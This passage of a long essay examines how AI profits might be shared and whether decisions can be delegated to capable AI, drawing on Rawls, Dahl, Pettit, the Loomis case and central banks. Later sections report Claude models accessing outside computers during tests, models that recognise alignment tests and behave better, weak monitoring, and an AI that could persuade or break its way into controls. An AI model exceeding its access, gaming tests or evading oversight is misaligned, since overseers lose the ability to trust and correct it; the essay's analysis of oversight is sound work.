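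The payment also has to reach the people who lost. If 1,000 workers each lose $60,000 and the city divides the owners' $60 million equally among its 25,000 residents, everyone gets $2,400 and each worker is still $57,600 short. An equal dividend may be a good idea for other reasons, but it compensates these workers poorly.

Even a payment that leaves everyone better off doesn't give the owners a right to go ahead. If your neighbour takes your car without asking and leaves you twice its price, you may be glad of the money, but the decision to sell was yours. Democracies generally forbid people to sell their votes even willingly, at any price, because the buyer would also gain power over everyone else. An AI company that shared its profits with the whole city would deserve some credit, but it would have no more right than before to choose which wall the city builds.

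Some losses are too large for anyone to compensate. If a system killed 1 percent of the world's people and its owners owed $10 million for each life, they would owe $820 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world. Even with enough money, they couldn't pay the dead. They could at least help the victims' families, but if the system killed everyone, there would be no families and no owners. Even if an analyst put a price on the deaths, multiplied it by a small probability, and found that the expected benefits were larger, the system would not really pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners could never compensate the losers.

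### Three claims to the same money

Suppose the system is safe and the owners have paid the workers their $60 million. Who should get the other $40 million?

The owners can argue that it belongs to them because they bought the computers, paid the engineers and risked losing everything. Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they get by fair means, however unequal the result. On that view the owners might not even owe the $60 million, since a company doesn't normally have to compensate workers whose employer it outcompetes.

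The best objection is that the owners made the system partly from things they didn't own. *Democratising AI*, a paper from 2023, notes that AI trained on human writing and art draws its value from "centuries of human effort". Bernie Sanders, a US senator, makes the same point in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The owners could reply that a novelist who learned to write from library books doesn't owe half her royalties to the people who wrote them. But an AI system might put the people it learned from out of work, which her novel doesn't do. Also, if the owners would have built the system for a profit of $10 million, the need to encourage investment can't justify giving them the remaining $30 million.

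In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what place in society they would have. He thought they would allow inequalities only if these made the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under that rule, the owners would get the $10 million they needed to build the system, and the rest would go wherever it most helped the poorest residents.

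Rawls's rule can produce strange results because it gives the worst-off group absolute priority. Suppose one policy gives every resident $1,000, and another gives the poorest tenth $999 each and everyone else $5,000. The rule favours the first policy, though many of the people who would get $4,000 less under it are nearly as poor as those who would get a dollar more. Rawls also meant the rule to apply within a single society, whereas many of the people whom AI leaves worst off may live in countries with no AI companies to tax.

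People can also claim a share because they bear the risk. Investors expect a return for risking their money, and everyone whom a dangerous system might kill is risking their life. Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks supports some claim of this kind. The claim would extend to people in every country, since extinction would affect them all. At $10 million per life, a 1 percent risk of death would be valued at $100,000 per person, and a payment of $1,000 would cover a risk of only 1 in 10,000.

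But an investor chooses her risk and can refuse a bad price. Nobody asked the other people who bear the risk, so anyone who pays them for it is assuming that they would have agreed to it. Their claim to a share of the benefits makes more sense as a claim to damages for a risk that a company has already imposed, and paying those damages doesn't make it permissible for the company to impose further risks.

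These claims can be combined up to a point. A government could leave investors enough profit to keep building, tax the rest, and spend it on workers who lost their jobs and on the poor. But whoever chose the proportions would have a good deal of power.

### Who sets the shares

Early proposals left this choice to the companies. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) suggested that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only economically transformative AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm the AI had done. Asking for the commitment early was clever because a company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by promising to share them. But each company would decide whether to sign and could negotiate the percentage, while the people the clause was meant to help would have no vote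 on either.

By 2026 the companies were proposing that governments do more of this. OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the plan as saying that policymakers and AI companies would "work together" on how to finance the fund, so the companies would help set their own contribution. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI presents its ideas as exploratory and invites people to choose among them democratically.

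According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI had talked with White House officials for over a year about a public fund, and proposed giving between 1 and 5 percent of its shares to start one. Altman has separately suggested an annual tax on large companies of 2.5 percent of their market value, paid in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 28. A legislature would set the tax rate and could change it, while a donation would leave more of the choice with the company.

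Such a gift could make the government a worse regulator. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict of interest. A government that owns part of a company loses money if it delays an unsafe product and the share price falls. The problem extends beyond AI companies, since the US government owned stakes in 41 businesses by December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

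Anthropic's proposals depend on how many people lose their jobs. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants and wage insurance if unemployment is around 5 percent, and expanded unemployment insurance at 10 percent. If unemployment rises to unprecedented levels, the government might need a basic income, public wealth funds or some way to share ownership of companies. Amodei's essay of the same title suggests paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Legislators would set these taxes and could change them, and Anthropic agrees that voluntary action by companies is no substitute. But most of Anthropic's plan would compensate people for losses, so the plan would give everyone else much less if AI made its owners very rich without putting many people out of work.

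Sanders's bill, which he introduced in June 2026, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax. His office estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual payout of 5 percent would give every American more than $1,000. That payment would be about the right compensation for a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, but Hubinger's estimate implies a risk roughly a hundred times larger.

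The bill would also create a seven-member commission to vote the public's shares and block decisions that harm Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) separates the bill's two aims, democratic control of the companies and a public share of their returns. It praises both but prefers another way to achieve them. The distinction is useful because either aim could succeed without the other. Non-voting shares could make people rich while leaving every decision to the companies, and a regulator could control the companies without owning any of them.

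Critics object to both parts of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns about the commission's power. That worry is reasonable, but the companies' executives already have much of this power without Senate confirmation. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that public ownership of shares would not by itself make companies pay for the disruption they cause to workers. In the flood city, the public would get part of the owners' $100 million, but the 1,000 workers would still have lost their wages.

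Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69 percent of survey respondents supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. The survey doesn't show how people would want the fund to vote its shares.

On December 2, 2026, South Korea's National Assembly voted 158 to 95, with nine abstentions, to create a Future Fund, according to Edaily's *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The fund will spend extra tax from the chip industry on new industries and regional development. It is expected to start in 2027 with at least 200 trillion won, or about $150 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The opposition wanted to repay government debt instead. It didn't get that, but the final agreement lets the government adjust only 20 percent of the fund's spending without parliament,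 down from 30 percent, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

That limit mattered within days. Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling party, wanted to use the extra tax for a national dividend, and some analysts thought the government could use its 20 percent to pay everyone about 150,000 won, or $114. But Rhie Sang-min, a budget researcher, says the 20 percent rule covers only existing programmes, so parliament would have to approve a new payment. The opposition called the dividend an attempt to buy votes and "a bill sent to future generations". Voters know which politicians will decide on the dividend and can replace them.

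Governments can share the use of AI as well as its profits. Bahk (2026), in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*, describes a Korean plan to give every citizen free access to essential AI services. Participating companies will receive computing power from the state and must keep the essential services free after that support runs out, though they may charge for premium ones. The government therefore sets the terms, including what counts as essential. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, argued that "if cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce". This is a good reason to provide access while people still have work that AI helps them do, but access would do less for workers whose employers have the same AI and no longer need them.

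### Letting machines divide the gains

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) considers a future in which hardly anyone can earn a living. He expects people to remain useful for some time, because workers can concentrate on the parts of their jobs that AI does badly. Eventually, he thinks, AI will become so capable and cheap that this stops working. People could then depend on an economy run by AI systems, which would give them resources according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment ultimately derived from human values. He lists this among several possibilities, including a basic income, and warns that all of them have "tons of possible problems".

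Under this arrangement the machines would set the shares, and Amodei doesn't specify who could change them. Basing the shares on human values would leave much undecided, because rewarding investment, helping the poorest and paying people for risk are all human values, and each would lead to a different division of the $40 million. Somebody would still have to choose among them, as the city had to choose between counting people and counting dollars.

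A reward also differs from a basic income because people have to earn it. A musician who depended on these payments would have reason to write whatever the systems rewarded. Musicians already have to please record companies and audiences, and nobody voted for their tastes either, but audiences differ, and a musician who fails with one can look for another. If all the AI systems judged people in much the same way, someone they rated as undeserving would have no alternative. The idea would be far less worrying if a legislature chose the formula, the machines only calculated the payments, and people could appeal to a human court, although the legislature would then be setting the shares instead of the machines.

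### Comfort without a vote

A supporter of handover might not mind who sets people's shares of the benefits as long as the shares are large. She might argue that if machines gave everyone excellent health care, a high income and plenty of free time, people would lose little by losing their votes, because one vote hardly ever changes an election and they might get more from the machines than any council ever gave them.

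Some people do make a trade like this. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and many of them moved there for higher wages although they can't vote. They evidently value the extra income more than a say in how the country is run, but the income doesn't give them that say. A nurse who moves to Dubai also keeps her citizenship at home and can go back if she dislikes the terms, whereas nobody could leave after a permanent worldwide handover.

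Losing political power also makes people's comfort less secure. As Kulveit and colleagues warned, a state that no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to look after them or pay them a dividend. Ball (2026) adds in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that such a state may not need human soldiers or police either, and that people could lose control even while they still vote. Elections alone may therefore not protect the dividend.

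Alaska shows how a vote can help. The state pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Two years after the cut, voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. The vote didn't guarantee the money, since the legislature didn't give him everything he asked for. But it let residents punish the people who had cut their payments and keep arguing about the amount. If a machine they couldn't remove had set the dividend, they could only have asked it to reconsider.

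Even if the machine is perfectly reliable and will never cut anyone's income, as supporters can suppose, people might disagree with it about what they need. Suppose the flood planner demolishes Lowfield and gives each tenant a bigger, drier flat on a hill. One tenant would rather have stayed in Lowfield, where her parents met, and accepted the risk of flooding. The planner has provided for her very well by its own measure, but she has lost her home and any power to stop this from happening again.

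Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, according to Mills. A Labrador can have a very pleasant life, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it has puppies and when the vet puts it down. That control is domination even if the owner is kind and the dog never objects. We don't think dogs have lost much, because they can't run their own affairs, but people can run theirs and many care about doing so.

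Rawls didn't think money could make up for this loss. He put equal basic liberties, including the right to vote, ahead of his rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off, so he wouldn't let a reasonably prosperous society give up political equality to make the poor richer. Leaders in the industry say something similar. Amodei thinks meaning, purpose and agency are ultimately more important than providing for people economically, and Ball writes that no amount of economic growth is worth the permanent loss of individual autonomy.

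They may be asking too much of the poor. A mother whose child will die without a medicine that only the machines can make could sensibly give up her vote to get it, and comfortable people are in no position to blame her. But she would be giving up something valuable because she had no better choice, and she couldn't give up her neighbours' votes. People who already have everything they need are a better test of whether comfort makes a vote worthless, and in the United States the rich vote at higher rates than the poor.

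## Delegating decisions while keeping the power to take them back

People who care about their votes don't have to vote on everything. Few voters could work out the right interest rate or tell whether a new medicine is safe, and democracies have long left such decisions to expert bodies. A city might be able to delegate decisions to a very capable machine planner in the same way, provided that the checks on those bodies would also work on a machine.

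### Why a central bank is not a ruler

A central bank's unelected officials set interest rates, which affect how much families pay for their homes and whether some people keep their jobs. Legislatures give these officials this power partly because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election, even if that causes inflation afterwards.

In Britain the government sets an inflation target of 2 percent a year, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it expects will meet that target. This is close to Christiano's division between aims and means, though the committee still makes some value judgments, such as how many jobs to risk for a faster fall in inflation. The committee publishes its minutes, and its members answer questions in Parliament. If inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the governor has to write a public letter explaining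 why. The governor serves for eight years and the outside members for three, so ministers can't easily dismiss anyone over an unpopular decision, but they choose who comes next. In an extreme economic emergency, ministers can take over the decision, though their order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) treats central banks as the best-developed model of delegation to experts. It divides their accountability into three parts: they publish what they do, have to justify it to somebody, and can suffer consequences for doing it badly. One part can fail while the others still work. If the minutes are hard to follow, members of Parliament can still question the governor, and if the governor's answers are evasive, ministers can still appoint somebody else next time.

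All of this depends on outsiders being able to tell how well the bank is doing. In October 2022 British prices were 11.1 percent higher than a year earlier, and anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target. It was harder to judge how much of this was the Bank's fault, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised gas prices. But Parliament could ask economists outside the Bank who knew about as much as those inside it. A city whose planner was far more capable than any engineer would have no comparable experts to ask.

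### The risk score in Eric Loomis's sentence

American courts have already had to decide how much a judge may defer to a machine she can't inspect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) began with a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement still let the judge consider them.

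Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included his scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely people like the defendant are to commit another crime. It rates defendants from one to ten on three scales, and Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether anyone should go to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

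Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the score, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the judge had sentenced him based on how other people behaved, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 answers listed in his COMPAS report, such as his number of arrests, even though he couldn't see how the program weighed them. It thought group data could help a judge who also looked at the individual. Including sex made the predictions more accurate, and Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex when sentencing him.

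But the court restricted how judges could use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn them that the method is secret, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. The report must also state that the makers didn't design the method for sentencing, and that some studies suggest it wrongly rates members of minorities as high risk more often than other people.

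Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court hadn't understood the program and wrote that it "needed all the help it could get." The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the court refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining the program.

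Loomis lost largely because the judge said afterwards that without the score "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and the Supreme Court accepted this. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and whenever it does, it is decisive in that case. The best defence of the ruling is that a score, like a letter from an employer, may tip a close case without settling cases in general. Even then, the defendant whose case it tips goes to prison, or stays there longer, because of a number that neither he nor the judge can explain.

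### An adviser who is nearly always right

COMPAS's predictions were not very good. Rost cites later research in which untrained volunteers did just as well with only a little information about each defendant, so a judge had plenty of reason to keep her own opinion. But if a better program were right 95 percent of the time, a judge who overruled it would usually be wrong, like the resident who second-guessed the planner's evacuation orders. She might conscientiously consider its advice in a thousand cases and follow it in every one. This would not break Wisconsin's rule, because she could nearly always find something in a defendant's record that independently supported the sentence.

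Judges would also hear about only some of their mistakes. Suppose a program rates 100 defendants as high risk, and 60 of them would commit another crime if released. If a judge ignores the program and releases one of those 60, newspapers will report the new crime and name the judge. If she follows it and imprisons all 100, 40 people will lose years of their lives needlessly, and nobody will ever find out which 40. So following the program will seem safer to her than it is, and the program's record will look better than it should.

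The distinction between informing and determining still makes sense if the judge has information that the program lacks. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances that the program doesn't consider. For example, a burglar may have just lost the use of his legs. But a more capable program would account for such circumstances too, and this reason for overruling it would gradually disappear.

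A more durable reason is that a sentence depends on more than a prediction. The court noted that sentencing also serves to deter other people and to punish the offender. A judge who knew exactly what a thief would do next year would still have to decide how much punishment he deserves for his past theft. "Inform, not determine" can therefore still hold when a program is very accurate if judges treat its advice as an answer to one of several questions, but not if they treat it as a recommended sentence.

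One way to test whether people are still overseeing a machine is to plant errors for them to catch. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff examine. A court system could give judges practice files with deliberately wrong scores and see how many they catch. Counting how often judges overrule the program would be easier but less useful, since a judge could keep her numbers up by overruling it at random.

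### Six tests and one shared weakness

In a thought experiment, Rost turns the adviser into an authority. This AI is vastly more capable than any human institution, but it has only a limited job, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Elected governments keep every power they haven't explicitly given it. They can suspend or replace it, and they have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

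Rost then applies six tests drawn mostly from political theory, after trying each one on an existing institution:

| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Problem with a far more capable AI | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Its reasoning may be beyond any human | New political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can it face consequences? | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Technical progress |
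| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It must accept limits it could escape | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | European Commission | It could get its way whenever it chose | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | European Union law-making | It does everything better, so its job keeps growing | Institutional design |
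| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Institutional design |

Existing institutions don't easily guarantee that delegated power can be taken back. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give one man almost unlimited power for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him and had to live among them afterwards. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar had the strongest army in the Roman world and became dictator for life.

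If enough national parliaments object that a proposed European Union law should be left to individual countries, the European Commission has to review it. Parliaments first did this in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposed law about the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support among governments. It did not concede that the parliaments were right, and it could legally have gone ahead with the proposal.

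Rost's central finding is that three checks that normally fail separately would fail together, because they all depend on the human ability to evaluate what the AI is doing. Citizens have to understand the AI's reasons to accept them, overseers have to evaluate its performance to hold it accountable, and people have to recognise a bad decision to contest it. Rost doesn't extend this finding to the other three checks, which fail for different reasons.

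In the flood city, suppose the council, an auditor and a court each review the planner's decisions, and each misses one bad decision in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad decision in 1,000 gets past all three. But if none of them understands hydrology and they all rely on the same retired engineer, who also misses one in ten, one bad decision in ten gets through. That is a hundred times as many, even though the city still has three reviewers.

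Rost thinks institutional design could fix two of the failures. Several AI systems that check one another would be safer than one that everything depends on. To stop the AI's job from growing, a constitution could make it hard for legislatures to hand over new powers, governments could agree in advance on what the AI may do in a crisis, and an independent body could rule on disputes about its limits. These remedies are sensible, but they may not avoid the shared weakness, because a court can't enforce a limit if it can't tell when the AI has crossed it. Limits would work better if anyone could see when they were broken. If the rule were "Never divert water into Lowfield", the tenants would notice the flooding, but if it banned "unreasonable" diversions, judges would again have to rely on the retired engineer.

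The finding that a radical gap in ability stops the usual checks from working is also partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for those checks to work. It would be more useful to know whether a real AI would create such a gap, and for which decisions.

Rost also considers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject an authority that nobody can understand. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, which rigged tests wouldn't do. Those results show that the tests aren't biased against every institution, but humans run all the existing ones, so the results can't show that the tests are fair to an authority that humans don't run.

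The claim about legitimacy seems the weakest, because it confuses how someone reaches a decision with how she justifies it. Nobody can trace how a judge's brain produces a verdict, but people can read her opinion and see whether it supports the verdict. A planner might find a new route for the wall by a method no human could follow, then justify it in two pages that any council could check. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly argues that people don't need a full explanation of every output. Published principles, short letters giving the reasons for important decisions, and a real chance to have those decisions reviewed could take its place. (Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is rightful, not that it is.) But this helps only if the letters give the actual reasons for the decisions, and a very capable system could write a persuasive letter for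 almost anything.

### A good ruler whom nobody can remove

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a wise minority *guardianship*, and in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he treated it as democracy's most serious rival. Guardians would need to know which goals are good and how to achieve them, and to want the public's good more than their own. Dahl doubted that any group could meet these demands or prove that it had. He distinguished guardianship, in which people give up the final say and can't get it back, from consulting experts. He saw nothing undemocratic in consulting experts, since a patient who follows her doctor's advice can still change doctors.

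As Rost notes, a superintelligent machine might know as much as Dahl thought guardians would need to know. That would remove a large part of his case against guardianship, but someone would still have to establish that the machine aims to do what is good for people. Its intelligence makes this harder to check, because a more intelligent machine could deceive people more convincingly. Dahl also thought that people become more responsible by governing themselves, partly through living with their own mistakes. A guardian that spared them those mistakes would also deprive them of practice in governing themselves.

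Now suppose that the planner's motives are perfect too. It governs the city for fifty years, listens to everyone, never takes a bribe and grants nearly every reasonable request, but nobody can remove or overrule it. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that the city's residents are not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not living under anyone who could interfere in your life at will. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him.

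Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply that people lose freedom to the extent that others are likely to interfere with them, not merely because others could. If the planner will certainly never mistreat the residents, its power to do so doesn't reduce their freedom. Pettit can answer that a slave has to flatter even a kind master to keep him kind. That is true of human masters, but it applies less to a machine that flattery doesn't affect.

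The residents also have a more practical reason to worry, however freedom is defined. They can't be certain that the planner will stay good. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that its aims go wrong, through a faulty update or a slow change in how it reads its instructions, the chance over fifty years is about 40 percent. A city that can't dismiss its planner would be stuck with a bad one permanently, rather than only until people noticed. Voters with the power to dismiss a planner might foolishly dismiss a good one, but they could reinstate it after a bad winter, so that mistake is usually easier to correct.

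Rost thinks a far more capable AI would dominate people however they arranged their institutions, because its power comes from the gap in ability. The usual republican remedy of reforming the institution or replacing the officials would not close that gap. But a gap in ability doesn't seem to be enough for domination. Chess programs have been much stronger than any human for decades and dominate nobody, because they control only chess pieces. A planner gets power over the residents when the city connects it to the gates and the budget, and the city can choose not to. Rost's argument is strongest for a system that could persuade people to give it access to the controls or could break into them. A limited mandate alone could not contain such a system.

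### Keeping the vote and losing the influence

British monarchs still formally have the power to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed. Queen Anne was the last to use it, in 1708, and it is now generally understood that monarchs have no choice but to approve.

Kulveit and colleagues, who warned that a state may neglect people whose work it no longer needs, argue that voters could lose influence in a similar way. They call the need for people's work an implicit control on governments and companies, which most people hardly notice because it has always existed. Explicit controls, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, would also weaken if machines replaced human workers and officials. Strikers would have little leverage over an employer who didn't need them, and voting for a different policy would achieve little if nobody in the government could carry it out. On this view, people could lose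 these controls even if the machines did what their owners wanted.

One cause is that people stop learning skills they don't expect to need, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose the flood city has 40 engineers who can run the gates by hand. Once the planner takes over, the city stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining engineers leave each year. The city has 14 after ten years and five after twenty. The council can still cancel the planner's contract with a single vote, but if it did so during a storm, it would have too few engineers to work the gates.

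People already depend on skills they don't have. Hardly anyone in a city could grow enough food to live on, yet nobody thinks farmers rule the city. Farmers are citizens who need schools, hospitals and customers, so they depend on everyone else in return. The planner may not depend on people in this way, because it needs electricity and perhaps not much else.

The city can slow this loss if it is willing to pay. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it worried that pilots were relying too much on autopilots. The city could likewise keep 20 engineers on the payroll and switch the planner off for a week each summer. The gates would run less well that week, and somebody on the council would complain every year about paying people to do the job worse than the planner does. But if the city can't manage without the planner for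 a calm week in July, it doesn't really have the power to stop using it.

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole. Drills like this would preserve one city's control over one system, but they wouldn't help much if the city's bank, suppliers and national government had all stopped relying on people.

### When checking is easier than doing

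The most hopeful reply to Rost is that overseers can be less capable than the system they oversee, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051, but they can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. Similarly, residents who couldn't forecast a tide can read the gauge afterwards, and a council that couldn't design a pump can see whether the street is dry.

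Judging the planner by its results works best when they arrive soon and everyone can see them, but the results of much government work don't. If the planner builds a wall that should hold back any flood short of the worst in 200 years, there is about a 90 percent chance that no flood that bad will come in the next 20 years. Until one came, a badly designed wall would look like a good one. Engineers could check the calculations instead, if they were able to follow them. Checking that a plan does what it should is also much easier than checking that it does nothing else. A council can confirm that the wall's gates open on time, but to rule out a hidden flaw in the software, it would have to know where to look.

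Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given them real access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for more cases. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. At five minutes each, reading the flagged transcripts would take one person almost 400 years of full-time work.

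The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. An earlier AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts. The company found the gap while gathering material to share with an outside evaluator, so the human process around the AI search caught an error that the search had missed.

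When an AI oversees a copy of itself, as when Claude reviews Claude, both may overlook the same things, and one might help the other hide something. Systems from different developers would probably share fewer faults, though many are trained on much the same text. Developers can also use an older, weaker model as the overseer if they have more reason to trust it. Rost cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, but how much they can oversee will depend on how fast the gap in capability grows.

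### What outside evaluators found

Anthropic was gathering the material for METR, a non-profit evaluator that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. METR's reviews are the best available evidence of how well people who are capable and well informed can check a frontier developer today.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, but it also lists ways this conclusion might be wrong. For example, the models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, or might notice more often that they are being tested. One section contains Claude's own review of the assessment.

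In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or how it had trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have been either more or less reassuring.

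An earlier review suggests why detection is so hard. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

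Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. If a test catches nine out of ten such models and never fails a safe one, passing it reduces the chance to about 0.5 percent. If most misaligned models recognise the test and behave, so that it catches only two in ten, passing it leaves the chance at about 4 percent. The company would see the same result in both cases, so it would need another way to find out how reliable the test was. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training has taught the models to do well on them.

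This is a serious problem for the reply that checking is easier than doing. People can check a forecast against the tide, but the METR researchers were trying to find out what a model would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, and nobody can measure that directly. Their main reassurance, that the models weren't capable enough, will also get weaker as the models improve. Rost may still be wrong that the checks must fail, since the science is young and better tests may come. But for now a council would be unwise to delegate anything if its only protection is the planner's good character. It can let the planner run the gates, where engineers can see a mistake within hours and take over.

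Some of the difficulty is about access rather than intelligence. In November METR published two further reviews after Anthropic had given it much more private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.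 The Bank of England can't redact parts of its governor's testimony that it would rather keep private, whereas METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it and can't summon the company's staff or replace its managers.

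## Public institutions that decide about frontier AI

A legislature can compel an AI company to answer questions, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to look inside the company. Three American states have passed laws that compel answers, and a governor, members of Congress, company leaders and political theorists have proposed other ways to decide how fast and how far AI should develop. These arrangements differ in who takes part, what they decide, whether the decisions are binding, and who can reverse them. Few would let the public refuse a project, though most would give the public more information about frontier AI.

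### Laws that make companies explain themselves

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people, and what they do about the danger. They must follow their framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

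The law leaves the most important choice to the company, which sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company may change a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It must publish its safety policy, follow or amend it, and report accidents, but the state can't use this law to stop it from taking a risk.

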